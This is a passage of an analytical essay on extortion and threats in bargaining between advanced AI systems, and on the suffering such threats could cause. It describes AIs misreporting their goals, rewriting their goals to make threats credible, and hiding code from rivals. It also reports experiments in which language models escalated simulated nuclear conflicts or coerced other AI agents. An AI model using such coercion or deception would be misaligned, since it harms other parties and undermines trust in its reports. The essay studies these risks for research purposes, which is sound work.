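The target may also be unwilling to do this. In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the "strategy-stealing assumption", the idea that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy whatever their rivals do. He says it could fail if good agents have moral rules against lying or stealing, if the most competitive strategy itself causes suffering, or if good values create weak points, such as the need to protect fragile humans.

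Concern for suffering wouldn't by itself stop an AI from threatening to destroy paperclips, since paperclips can't suffer. A rule against making threats would stop it, and so would a fear that the conflict could escalate and cause suffering.

Forethought draws the conclusion that people with the right moral values could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat. In the 80/20 case the target's share drops by 30 units, and the successor uses them to make paperclips. No animal or person has suffered, and an observer who counted only executed threats would find nothing wrong. (The damage from threats that are carried out could be far greater still.)

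The asymmetry shrinks if the threatener also dislikes what it threatens to create. Suppose *k* is 21 and the paperclip AI minds suffering half as much as the target does, measured by how many units each would give up to prevent it. Diverting 5 units would still harm the target by 105, but the threatener would now lose 57.5, made up of the 5 units and 52.5 from the suffering. Its gain from the threat falls from 50 units to about 24, less than half of what it would risk. Baumann suggests that reducing the differences between agents' values could make threats less attractive. Even slight concern limits the ratio of the target's loss to the threatener's. If the threatener minds suffering a tenth as much as the target does, the target's loss can never exceed ten times the threatener's, however few resources it takes to create the suffering.

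Several AIs may also share the exposed value. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a variant in which the button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of $10,000 belonging to one. If the ten agree to punish any extortionist, the threatener gains less from each victim and risks as much as before. If they don't coordinate, the threatener can target them one at a time. If it threatens all ten at once, each may refuse in the hope that the others will pay. Baumann is unsure whether potential targets would do better to split up or to join together.

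### What verification reveals

When two AIs agree on a merged goal and check it, each sees the other's utility function. A rival that can read this function learns which outcomes the target ranks lowest and how much the target would give up to prevent each one, so it knows what to threaten and the value of *k*.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, analyse a similar problem between two countries that are close to war over territory. The second country could get better terms by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Without that information, the first country won't attack either place, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. So the second country may keep the inspectors out even if its army is strong.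 If the first country then thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little for a strong country to accept, and they fight.

As a remedy, DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a commitment that reveals private information only to a party whose own commitment meets agreed conditions. An AI could use this to disclose its utility function only to a rival that had already bound itself not to exploit the information. The two would have to be able to verify such a commitment, and it would come too late if the rival had already guessed the utility function. The remedy also does not settle the terms of the deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with these abilities can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each at least what it could expect if the others punished it, and some of those outcomes are very one-sided.

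An AI might prefer to hide or misreport what it cares about. As *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* points out, a threatener chooses its target based on what it believes the other's goals are, so a false report protects the AI only while the threatener believes it. In a merger, even a successful lie has a serious drawback, because the successor will pursue the reported goals. For example, if an AI completely hides its concern about suffering, the successor will have no reason to avoid causing suffering.

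Understating the concern has a similar drawback. Suppose the true *k* is 21 and the AI reports 5. A threat to divert 5 units then gains the threatener only 10 units instead of 50. But a successor with equal weights would prevent the disvalue from one unit only if doing so took less than 5 units from the other goal, whereas the AI would have accepted any loss below 21. The threatener might also respond by threatening to divert 25 units, which is enough to take everything at the reported *k*. Carrying out that threat would cause five times as much suffering as carrying out the one it would have made against an honest target.

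### When threats are not cheap

The case that these threats use few resources relative to what they gain is strongest when *k* is high. At *k* = 21, the threat to divert 5 units remains profitable unless the threatener loses 50 units or more to preparation and penalties. At *k* = 3, the same threat gains 5 units, so a button that uses up 5 units would cancel the gain. Showing that a threat uses few resources relative to its gain therefore requires estimating *k* and *p*, not just pointing out that the threatener doesn't mind suffering.

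Low credibility also reduces the gain, though a threatener can compensate by threatening to divert more. If the target puts credibility at 20%, the threat to divert 5 units at *k* = 21 gains 10 units instead of 50. A threat to divert 25 units would bring the gain back to 50 if it were equally credible. But the threatener would then stand to lose 25 units instead of 5, and the target might well find the larger threat harder to believe.

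The losses that other agents can impose on a threatener could shrink as AI advances. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that if AI systems become better at attacking each other and defences don't keep up, coercion could take fewer resources, become more widespread and perhaps be harder to detect. If threats are harder to detect, third parties will be less able to punish them.

A threatener gains nothing if it can't collect what it demands. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives the example of someone whose only asset is a PhD. A rival able to erase the degree and all memory of it would have nothing to demand, since the owner can't hand the degree over. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that threats are less attractive if the target can pretend to give in and then secretly sabotage what the threatener wanted. A merger removes both protections, because each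 AI hands over everything it has and the other can check what the successor will do with it.

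## Finding out how a threat could end up being carried out

Carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he pulls out of the local market. If Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she has wasted $100 and his business suffers. Two well-informed parties should foresee this and settle first.

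Clifton's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives payoffs for a similar threat. If the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Without a threat, both get 0. A threatener that is still free to choose after a refusal won't carry out the threat, because it would lose 2 and gain nothing. The target can therefore safely refuse, and there is no point in making the threat. If the threatener has visibly bound itself to carry out the threat, the target gives in, because losing 5 is better than losing 10, so the threat isn't carried out in this case either.

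A threat can end up being carried out when the two sides disagree about which case they are in. With these numbers, a threatener gains on average by binding itself if it thinks the target is more than 29% likely to give in. If it binds itself when the target has already bound itself to refuse, it will have to carry out the threat.

The puzzle also assumes that the threatener would rather not do the harm. But an AI could value harm to a rival for its own sake, as Clifton notes in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* Training might produce such spite if it rewarded an AI for beating others instead of for its own score. Clifton thinks spite is unlikely to be so strong that an AI loses nothing from conflict. Milder spite would still reduce *c* and leave fewer deals that the AI prefers to conflict.

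### Commitments that clash

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) imagines a buyer and a seller haggling over a house in a culture where the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. If each knows the other's limit, whoever first names a price with these words wins, since the other can only accept or refuse. Now suppose they bargain by post. The buyer signs a letter promising to pay no more than $16,000, and the seller signs one promising to accept no less than $19,000. Each is bound before reading the other's letter, so there is no sale.

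AIs could get stuck in the same way. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe an AI that has to split $100 with another agent and rewrites its goals so that getting less than $80 would be terrible for it. The other agent will probably let it have $80. But if both have made the same change, they get nothing.

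Each AI may take this risk knowingly. Suppose two AIs would split 100 units equally if neither committed to anything. Either can commit to a threat that wins it a 60/40 split if the other has made no commitment. If both commit, they carry out their threats and get nothing. An AI does better on average by committing if it thinks there is less than a 20% chance that the other will. If each commits with exactly that probability, they carry out their threats 4% of the time, and each gets 48 units on average instead of the 50 from an equal split.

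Even two AIs that only want to be fair could be in this position. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, imagines two that each resolve to punish bullies but use different bargaining rules to decide what counts as bullying. One uses Nash's rule and the other the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Take the curved frontier discussed earlier and a threat that would harm the target by 0.5 and that the threatener would lose nothing by carrying out. Nash's rule gives the threatener 0.81 and the target 0.59, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them 0.76 and 0.65. If the threatener insists on 0.81 and the target on 0.65, no deal satisfies both. The rules differ by less than 0.06 for either side, but if there is no deal and the threat is carried out, the threatener gets 0 and the target −0.5.

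### Not knowing what the other side would accept

A threatener may also gamble on how much the target will concede. Suppose the paperclip AI thinks there is a 70% chance that the target would give up 30 units to prevent the harm, and a 30% chance that it would give up only 10. The paperclip AI can make one final demand, and would lose 5 units by carrying out the threat. A demand for 10 units would always succeed, but a demand for 30 would gain it 19.5 units on average (0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 5). So it demands 30, with a 30% chance of having to carry out the threat. If it would lose 40 units by doing so, demanding 30 would gain it only 9 on average, and it would demand 10 instead. A smaller loss from carrying out the threat (a low *c*) therefore makes the threat more likely to be carried out, as well as more profitable.

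Targets could prevent this by proving how much they would give up. Those that would give up only 10 units want to prove it, and once they can, the threatener can infer that any target that stays silent would give up more. It then asks each target for no more than that target would give up, and every target settles. But Miller and colleagues explain why an AI might not want to be so transparent. In their example, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroys it if it knows the castle is weak, and only raids the fields if it is unsure. If the AI can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. It therefore destroys the castle whenever it is weak, which is half the time. If everyone knows that the AI can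 lie, the attacker ignores its announcements and only raids the fields.

When neither side can prove its strength, a peaceful deal must satisfy the strongest version of each side that the other thinks possible. Clifton's agenda takes this condition from a model of war by Fey and Ramsay. If a strong paperclip AI would expect to get 55 units from a war and a strong thumbtack AI would expect 50, no split of 100 units is sure to prevent war, even if both AIs are in fact weak. Superintelligence may not solve this problem completely, because an AI civilisation's willingness to fight could depend on so many details that a rival could discover it only by running resource-intensive simulations.

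The target also has to believe that giving in will prevent the harm. Schelling observes that a threat of massive destruction works only if it comes with an implied promise not to destroy those who comply. A target that expects the harm anyway, or another demand the next day, has little reason to comply.

### Protecting a reputation

A threatener that expects to face other targets may carry out a threat to get them to concede more. If it loses 5 units by doing so but persuades each of ten later targets to concede one more unit, it gains 5 units overall. Targets may similarly refuse to concede in order to discourage later threats. If both sides have a reputation to protect, neither wants to back down.

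Schelling points out that people use this deliberately. A union negotiating with many employers can say that a concession to one would weaken it against all the others. The audience can even be the other party, if the two will bargain again. Public talks make such a pledge stronger because more people would see a retreat, so parties that fear a stalemate may agree to negotiate in secret.

Miller and colleagues expect reputation to matter less among AIs that can rewrite their own goals. An AI that broke its word could later change itself so that others would believe its promises again. It therefore has less to lose by breaking its word, and others will give less weight to its record. An AI would also have less reason to carry out a threat to protect its reputation.

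### Errors and threats that leave something to chance

Threats can also fail by accident. The target may misunderstand a threat, or be unable to comply because of a commitment the threatener doesn't know about. Schelling works out how a threatener should allow for this. Suppose the threatener gains 1 if the target complies, and both sides lose 9 if the threat is carried out. If the threat has a 10% chance of failing by accident, the threatener on average gains 0.9 from successes and loses 0.9 from failures, so it has no reason to make the threat.

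The threatener does better with a lottery, where it threatens to do the harm only with some probability. Suppose the target gains 1 by defying the threat if it escapes punishment, and loses 9 if it doesn't. It will comply if the chance of punishment is slightly above 10%. A threat to do the harm with that probability is worth about 0.81 to the threatener and leads to harm about once in every 100 threats. Nobody would have threatened certain harm on these terms, so here the lottery increases the number of executed threats.

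Making a threat can itself be dangerous. In Schelling's example, a passenger pulls a gun on the driver, who speeds up and threatens to kill them both unless the passenger throws the gun out of the window. The passenger has no reason to believe the threat until the car speeds up, and once it is speeding, they may crash before the passenger can comply.

Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" applies the same idea to war. Others might not believe a government that said it would deliberately start an all-out nuclear war over a small dispute. But the government can still enter a limited war that both sides know could get out of control. It then only needs to show that it can't rule out the worst outcome while the fighting lasts. An AI that couldn't bind itself to do harm might likewise start a process that it didn't fully control. A target that defied the AI once and came to no harm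 would learn little about the danger, since the same risk could still lead to harm the next time. Anyone checking a merger for threats would need to look for such processes as well as for explicit commitments.

### Threats in experiments with AI models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games in total. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, truthfully or not. Occasionally the simulation replaced a move with a more aggressive one, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

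Threats seldom worked, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident turned a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

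In one of those two games, GPT-5.2 had spent 18 turns making threats that went further than its actions. Gemini noticed the pattern and predicted a conventional attack on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. Games could also escalate when the models believed each other. When Claude played itself, each copy found the other highly credible, but they used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game was over by turn 7. Payne concludes that credibility can speed up escalation. However, two copies of GPT-5.2 trusted each other's signals just as much and played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. Each pairing played only one game, so the difference may come from the models' other tendencies.

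These models were playing roles, and the instructions described one of the leaders as inclined to take risks, which may partly explain why nobody made concessions. They also couldn't read each other's code or sign a binding deal. The experiment is therefore better evidence about threats between AIs that can't reliably commit than about bargaining between AIs that can.

Other experiments have studied only part of the process. In a benchmark described in Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026), an AI manager deals with an AI subordinate that refuses a task. Anthropic's models did not escalate to threats, while those of every other developer tested did. Those other models were highly coercive when the test presented the two AIs as manager and subordinate instead of as peers, but according to the paper, this framing also made models more aware that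 they were being tested. Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals in 101 scenarios in which models were threatened. The models only had to decide whether to give in, and nobody carried out the threats.

### How AIs could bind themselves

People find it hard to make commitments they can't escape. Schelling's house buyer could bet a third party $5,000 that the buyer won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller could then offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The law helps people bind themselves to contracts, but Clifton notes that it typically doesn't let a threatener ask to be locked up if they fail to carry out their threat.

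An AI might instead be able to rewrite its own goals to make its threats believable. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants Alice to play nicely. It can promise to reward her if she does or threaten to punish her if she doesn't, but once she has acted, following through only uses up resources, so she has no reason to believe either statement. The AI can make both believable by giving itself a strong dislike of breaking its word and letting her see the change. If she then plays nicely, the AI does better even by its old goals.

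The change works only if others can see it. An AI could show its code, or several AIs could submit their code to a program that reveals only their utility functions. But an AI would serve its old goals even better if it only appeared to have changed. Miller and colleagues therefore expect rivals to look for hidden code that would later restore those goals.

Reading code can also make cooperation stable without any change of goals. Clifton's agenda describes a result by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's code. If one player submits a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, the other has a reason to submit the same program, because any other program would be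 betrayed. However, a player's action may not match its program's choice. If two robots play by pressing buttons, one can verify that the other's program chose to cooperate without knowing that the robot will press the right button.

An AI could also commit to a threat by building a successor to carry it out, just as two AIs can build one to carry out their treaty. AIs might agree on a system for checking code that certifies only commitments to honour a deal, much as the law enforces contracts but not threats. Threateners would then lose one way to prove that they had bound themselves, but they could still show their code to a target directly.

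Improving AIs' ability to commit doesn't always reduce the number of threats they carry out. In the game at the start of this section, a target loses 5 by giving in and 10 if the threat is carried out, so it should refuse if it thinks there is less than a 50% chance that the threatener has really bound itself. If all threateners are bluffing, targets refuse and no threats are carried out. Suppose instead that 40% have bound themselves, without realising that targets can't verify it. Targets still refuse, and 40% of the threats are carried out. If the share rises to 60%, targets give in and no threats are carried out. Clifton warns that small improvements in AIs' ability to commit could therefore increase the losses from conflict, even if perfect commitment would remove some of its causes.

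Transparency can similarly help or hurt. Clifton points out that a country that watches its rival closely may catch it building a doomsday device before the device can back up a threat. But a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

### The race to commit first

An AI that can make binding commitments has a reason to make them before its rival does. Kokotajlo describes agents that consider only the consequences of their choices as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in, and they usually give in to anyone who has already made a credible threat. The first to commit can therefore dictate terms, where "first" means before learning what the other has committed to, not necessarily earlier in time. So an AI gains from committing when it knows least about the other side and is most likely to choose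 badly.

Kokotajlo argues that even superintelligent AIs might commit too early, because each would gain by committing before the others, even though they would all benefit if everyone waited and learned more. They might make their most important commitments while they were much less wise than they would later become.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) can protect itself by not simulating its rival until it has made its own commitment, so that the rival's commitments don't influence it. But if two AIs both do this, each chooses its demands without knowing the other's, and the demands may clash. The post's author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and then claimed only that the method could keep slightly incompatible demands from ending in disaster.

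Another reply is that AIs can make their commitments conditional. In the earlier example, each could expect 48 units if both gambled on demanding 60. If each instead commits to carrying out its threat only when the other refuses an equal split, both get 50. Clifton calls these "careful commitments" and notes that they fail if the AIs use different bargaining rules or estimate each other's payoffs differently. They also fail against a rival that has already bound itself to demand 60, since the two commitments conflict and both AIs get nothing. A rival that learns of the careful commitment before making its own does best to accept 50, so the outcome still depends on who learns what first.

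AIs could also agree in advance on what to do if their commitments clash. In Clifton's version, they move to a second round of bargaining, then to a third if that fails. The result depends on how good the fallback is. If a clash in the same example leaves each AI with 45 units instead of nothing, both will demand 60, because demanding 60 now gets each of them more whatever the other does. Neither carries out a threat, but each ends up with 45, less than the 48 it could expect without the fallback. An AI that counted only its own units would reject this arrangement, but one that feared executed threats might accept it. A fallback that gave each AI 49 units would suit both kinds of AI.

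Agents will still sometimes have to commit without knowing what others have committed to, so Clifton doesn't expect better verification or mergers to eliminate clashes.

### What a completed merger removes

Once two AIs have handed everything to a successor, they can't carry out threats against each other, and it no longer matters what either was hiding about its strength or resolve. But a device that one of them set up before signing, to do harm unless certain terms are met, can still do that harm after the handover if nobody dismantles it. The checks on the handover therefore have to cover such devices too.

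Until the handover is complete, threats can still be carried out for all the same reasons. AIs that can't read each other could redesign themselves to be readable, but Clifton points out that this may take time and leave them at a disadvantage. AIs might also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can build successors or inspect each other, in which case they may at first be little better than people at avoiding such conflicts. A handover in small steps must also keep the two sides balanced, because a side that is about to become weaker may prefer to fight before that happens.

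Outsiders can still threaten AIs that have adopted a shared goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI that have each adopted a goal giving equal weight to both objects. A powerful third AI, which likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 20 paperclips and 20 thumbtacks, while giving in would lead to 100 thumbtacks and no paperclips. With equal weights, war is worth 20 and giving in is worth 50, so they give in. After agreeing to change its goal twice, the former paperclip AI ends up trying to rid the universe of paperclips.

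To prevent this, Miller and colleagues suggest that the paperclip AI should have joined only on the condition that it would never change its goal again unless its original goal also benefited. It would then refuse the third AI's demand, since 20 paperclips are better than none. If the third AI had really bound itself, the result would be war.

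## Weighing the suffering that executed threats would cause

A war over paperclips and thumbtacks would destroy only things that can't suffer. If one side wants to prevent suffering and the other threatens to cause it, the same kind of bargaining failure could lead to an s-risk. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines s-risks as risks of severe suffering on a scale far beyond everything that has happened on Earth.

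Such suffering could occur even if most of the future went well. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a million of them suffered severely, that would be 10¹⁹ minds, more than a billion times the number of people alive today.

### Deliberate and incidental suffering

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts these risks by how the suffering comes about. Incidental suffering is a by-product of something else, as in factory farming, where the cheapest way to produce meat makes animals miserable. Baumann doesn't count factory farming itself as an s-risk, because an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Agential suffering is deliberate, and Baumann's examples include sadism, hatred and revenge. Natural suffering, such as that of wild animals on other planets, involves no powerful agent.

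Baumann places threats in the agential category, as something that might happen during an escalating war. But a threatener need not be cruel and can be as indifferent to suffering as a factory farmer. DiGiovanni points out in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that AIs may create disvalue as a tactic even if none of them wants it for its own sake.

A farmer who doesn't care whether animals suffer would switch to a painless method if it cost no more, but a threatener would switch only if the target cared as much about preventing the painless substitute. People who care about animals can also pay farmers to treat them better, whereas an AI's concern for animals gives a threatener a reason to threaten to harm them.

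### Why some researchers rank threats so high

In 2019, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks, introduced Clifton's agenda, its plan for studying conflict between AIs. In doing so, the group wrote that threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AIs or by people using AI, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Expected suffering weights each outcome by its probability, so an unlikely outcome can rank high if it would be bad enough.

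One of the group's reasons was that threats have endangered civilisation before, most obviously during the Cold War. The group also expected the possible damage to grow as AI becomes more powerful. Clifton similarly argues that the losses from failed bargaining could grow massively as the parties become more capable. DiGiovanni's guide adds that most of the goals an AI could have are indifferent to suffering, so an AI that wants suffering for its own sake would be unusual, but threats give an indifferent AI a reason to cause it.

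None of this amounts to an estimate. The Cold War shows that rational governments will make terrible threats, but they never carried out the worst of them. The argument about capabilities concerns how bad a failure could be, and gives little evidence of how often one would happen.

*'S-risks'*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that outcomes worse than human extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself. It adds that the probability is hard to judge because fewer than 50 people work explicitly on s-risks. A low probability is consistent with the ranking, since threats could be one of the largest sources of expected suffering even if every source is improbable.

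Baumann's typology gives a better reason for doubt. People tend to treat examples that come easily to mind as more typical than they are, and Baumann thinks the s-risks described so far might be only a small fraction of the total. A threat between two AIs is easy to overrate because it makes a clear story with a motive and a victim.

The Center on Long-Term Risk now has one programme on preventing catastrophic conflict between AIs and another on malicious personas, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). Language models can develop such personas after training on narrow examples of bad behaviour, and an AI with one might cause suffering without trying to gain a concession.

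### The share of resources that cancels everything good

Suppose that a unit of resources can produce either 1 point of value or *r* points of disvalue. If executed threats use a share *f* of all resources and everything else goes to producing value, the total as a share of the best possible future is

(1 − *f*) − *rf*

Net value reaches zero when *f* = 1/(1 + *r*). With *r* = 9 and 100 units of resources, threats that use 4 units leave 96 points of value and create 36 of disvalue, for a net value of 60. Threats that use 10 units leave 90 points of value and create 90 of disvalue, so the net value is zero. At 20 units, the net value is −100, compared with +100 in a future without threats.

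| Disvalue per unit (*r*) | Share that cancels half the value | Share that cancels all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 9 | 5% | 10% |
| 21 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 99 | 0.5% | 1% |

Ethics and technology can combine to make *r* high. If a moral view gives suffering three times as much weight as happiness, and a unit of resources can produce three times as much suffering as happiness, then *r* is 9. Sotala and Gloor also describe the view that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering as bad as torture. No finite *r* can represent that view, which implies that a single executed threat causing such suffering could make the whole future worse than an empty universe.

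For a target that values every unit of resources equally, *r* equals the *k* used earlier, so the same number that makes a threat profitable also makes it destructive if it fails.

The formula assumes that all the other resources produce something good, which isn't true in the case of the two AIs with guarded borders. If talks fail, the AI that cares about suffering has 45 units, and the paperclip AI uses whatever it doesn't spend on the threat from its own 45 to make paperclips, which are worth nothing to the target. At *r* = 21, the paperclip AI therefore needs only about 2.1 units, rather than 4.5, to cancel all the value the target can produce. If it diverts 5 units, the target ends up at 45 − 105 = −60.

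### How large a threat would need to be

Forethought argues that even a small risk of executed threats could greatly reduce the expected value of the future. In the earlier example, where two AIs each gamble on committing first, they carry out their threats 4% of the time. If they spend a quarter of all resources on harm each time this happens, executed threats use 1% of resources on average. If *r* is 99, that harm cancels the entire expected value of the future.

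But a threatener might not commit a quarter of all resources, since it has no reason to threaten more than it needs to get what it wants. On a straight frontier, threatening to divert 5 units is enough to win everything at *r* = 21, and just over 1 unit is enough at *r* = 99. In both cases, carrying out the threat would cause slightly more than 100 units of harm, because a threatener that produces disvalue more efficiently needs to divert fewer resources.

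The damage is then much smaller than in the previous example. If the threat fails at *r* = 99, the target ends up at about −56 instead of the 50 it would get from an equal merger. With a 4% chance of failure, and an equal merger otherwise, its expected result falls from 50 to about 46, which is a serious loss but leaves most of the value intact.

Low credibility, a curved frontier or a target that understates its concern can give a threatener reason to threaten more harm, and a spiteful threatener may not care about keeping it to a minimum. Several threateners may also make separate commitments. An AI might continue the harm after it had stopped serving any purpose, simply because its commitment had no end date, and this would use more resources. Anyone checking a merger should therefore find out how much harm each commitment requires and when that harm stops, as well as how likely the commitment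 is to come into force.

### How the damage depends on the moral view

The discussion so far has assumed that value increases in proportion to resources. Forethought also considers other relationships between the two. It assumes that executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources, and asks whether the future would be "mostly-great", meaning that it achieves most of the value it could have.

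Some moral views set a limit on how good the future can be. Suppose there are 100 units of resources and one unit is enough to reach the limit, which is 1 point. The effect of threats then depends on whether the view adds goods and bads together before applying the limit or counts them separately. The table compares these cases, assuming that everyone who isn't carrying out threats produces as much good as the limit allows.

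| Moral view | *r* | Best possible total | Total if threats use 1 unit | Total if threats use 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited good, summed jointly with bads | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Limited good, summed jointly with bads | 99 | 1 | 0 | −400 |
| Limited good, counted separately, equal limit on bad | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited good, counted separately, no limit on bad | 1 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Unlimited good | 1 | 100 | 98 | 90 |
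| Unlimited good | 99 | 100 | 0 | −400 |

In the first row, threats make no difference. If they use 5 units, people can produce 6 points of good instead of 1, which brings the total back to the limit. Forethought considers a mostly-great future likely in this case, but unlikely if bads weigh heavily, because there may not be enough resources to offset them. Even then, the spare resources help. At *r* = 99, the total stays at its limit of 1 until threats use about 0.99 units, whereas on a view with no limit on the good, nearly all the value would already be lost by then.

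Counting goods and bads separately removes this protection. Once the good has reached its limit, more of it can't offset any bad, so even at *r* = 1 a threat that uses one unit cancels all the good. If the bad has an equal limit, the future probably reaches both limits and has a total value of zero. If the bad has a much larger limit or none, the future is probably worse than nothing. Forethought therefore considers a mostly-great future unlikely on all these views. This conclusion wouldn't hold if the limit on the bad were much smaller than the limit on the good. For example, if the limits were 0.2 and 1, the total couldn't fall below 0.8 once the good had reached its limit.

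When good is unlimited and *r* is 1, threats do little damage, but Forethought still calls the outcome uncertain because other agents will control most of the resources. People who hold such a view may have only, say, 20 of the 100 units. They could do better if the same resources could serve several goals at once. For example, minds that are happy and wise might satisfy both people who value happiness and people who value wisdom. Forethought doubts that this is likely for people who want as much as possible of one specific thing. If bads also weigh heavily, threats cancel much of the value these people do get.

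Of these cases, a mostly-great future is therefore likely only in the one where good is limited, goods and bads are summed jointly, and bads don't weigh much. Since nobody knows which moral view is correct, Forethought concludes that preventing threats is worth considerable effort, even if prevention uses up resources. It is unsure whether a legal system could prevent them in a lasting way that all sides would accept. Existing laws against blackmail and extortion don't cover every threat that destroys value, which suggests a clear line may be hard to draw.

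### Threats between AIs with alien goals

The main objection to ranking threats so high is that most AIs might not care about suffering. A threat has to involve something the target dislikes, so if the paperclip AI threatens the thumbtack AI, it will threaten to destroy thumbtacks. Even if the two carried out such threats against each other for a long time, the result would be no worse, by human standards, than the paperclips and thumbtacks they would otherwise have made.

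Conflict between AIs need not cause suffering, since an executed threat might only destroy something like thumbtacks. Forethought's calculations therefore apply only to threats to bring about what is really bad. If executed threats use 5% of resources but four fifths of that goes on destroying thumbtacks, the relevant share is 1%.

Suffering could still follow as a by-product of the conflict. DiGiovanni's guide describes how a civilisation might run detailed simulations to predict how others will behave, and how those simulations might contain minds that suffer, though philosophers disagree about whether simulated minds could suffer. An AI might use such simulations to find out whether a rival would fight, so even successful bargaining could cause suffering. But AIs would have other uses for simulations, so preventing threats would remove only part of this risk.

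The other way is that a party to the conflict cares about suffering. One such party is enough, so the objection becomes weaker as the number of AIs grows. If each of ten AIs independently has a 10% chance of caring about suffering, there is a 65% chance that at least one does. But if all ten come from the same training method, they may all care or all not care, and the chance could be as low as 10%.

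An AI doesn't need good values to be a target. An AI that only wanted people to give it high ratings would still lose something if a rival made those people miserable. Threats could also target the humans who control an AI, since an AI that follows human instructions is bargaining on behalf of people who do care about suffering. The objection is therefore most reassuring about conflicts after humans have lost all influence, between AIs whose goals have no connection to human feelings.

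### What this implies for giving one AI humane values

If the objection is right that threats cause deliberate suffering only when a party cares about suffering, then giving an AI humane values can make it a target for such threats.

Take two AIs that each have the same independent chance *q* of caring about suffering, and suppose that only a mixed pair is dangerous. Two indifferent AIs have no reason to threaten suffering, and two that care equally would both be hurt by it. The chance of a mixed pair is

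2*q*(1 − *q*)

which is 18% when *q* is 10%, rises to 50% when *q* is 50%, and falls back to 18% when *q* is 90%. Efforts to give AIs humane values could therefore increase this particular risk at first and reduce it only once they succeed with most AIs.

DiGiovanni gives further reasons why aligning AI with human values may not reliably reduce s-risks. AIs with human values might spread sentient life widely without doing much about the suffering in it. Alignment could also give cruel people control of a powerful technology. An attempt at alignment that nearly succeeds might be worse than one that fails completely, because it gives the AI a goal concerning suffering but may lead it to increase suffering instead of reducing it. For example, a bug once made an OpenAI language model produce as much text that people rated badly as it could, when it was supposed to avoid such text.

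The Center for Reducing Suffering, another research group, thinks persuading people to care about more kinds of beings is important for the future, but similarly warns that this could backfire if it provokes severe conflict over altruistic values.

None of this shows that an indifferent AI would be safer. Suppose that two indifferent AIs would use 2 of their 100 units of resources in ways that cause suffering as a by-product. If one of them had humane values instead, their merged successor would prevent nearly all of this suffering, since doing so takes few resources. Suppose also that there is a 4% chance that the talks fail and the other AI uses 5 units to carry out a threat, an expected 0.2 units. The humane AI would then reduce expected suffering unless a unit used to carry out a threat causes more than about ten times as much suffering as a unit that causes it as a by-product.

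Suffering from executed threats could be much worse per unit of resources than by-product suffering, because a threatener tries to get as much disvalue as possible out of each unit, while no one is trying to maximize by-product suffering. The comparison could go either way, and nobody has good figures for it. Even so, an AI with humane values needs protection against threats, particularly if its rivals don't share those values. In a merger between two AIs with alien goals, by contrast, rewarding threats changes who gets the resources but gives neither side a reason to threaten suffering.

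### Why little has been published

Forethought notes that there is very little public writing about threats, and that people are reluctant to share their research because learning about the topic can sometimes make threats more likely. Forethought considers the subject important but says it hasn't looked far into it.

The strength of this reason depends on what someone would publish. A list of effective harms would help threateners and hardly anyone else. The basic theory has been public since Nash's 1953 paper, and a superintelligent AI could work it out without help. But humans and weaker AIs might need help, and commitments they make early could bind more capable AIs later.

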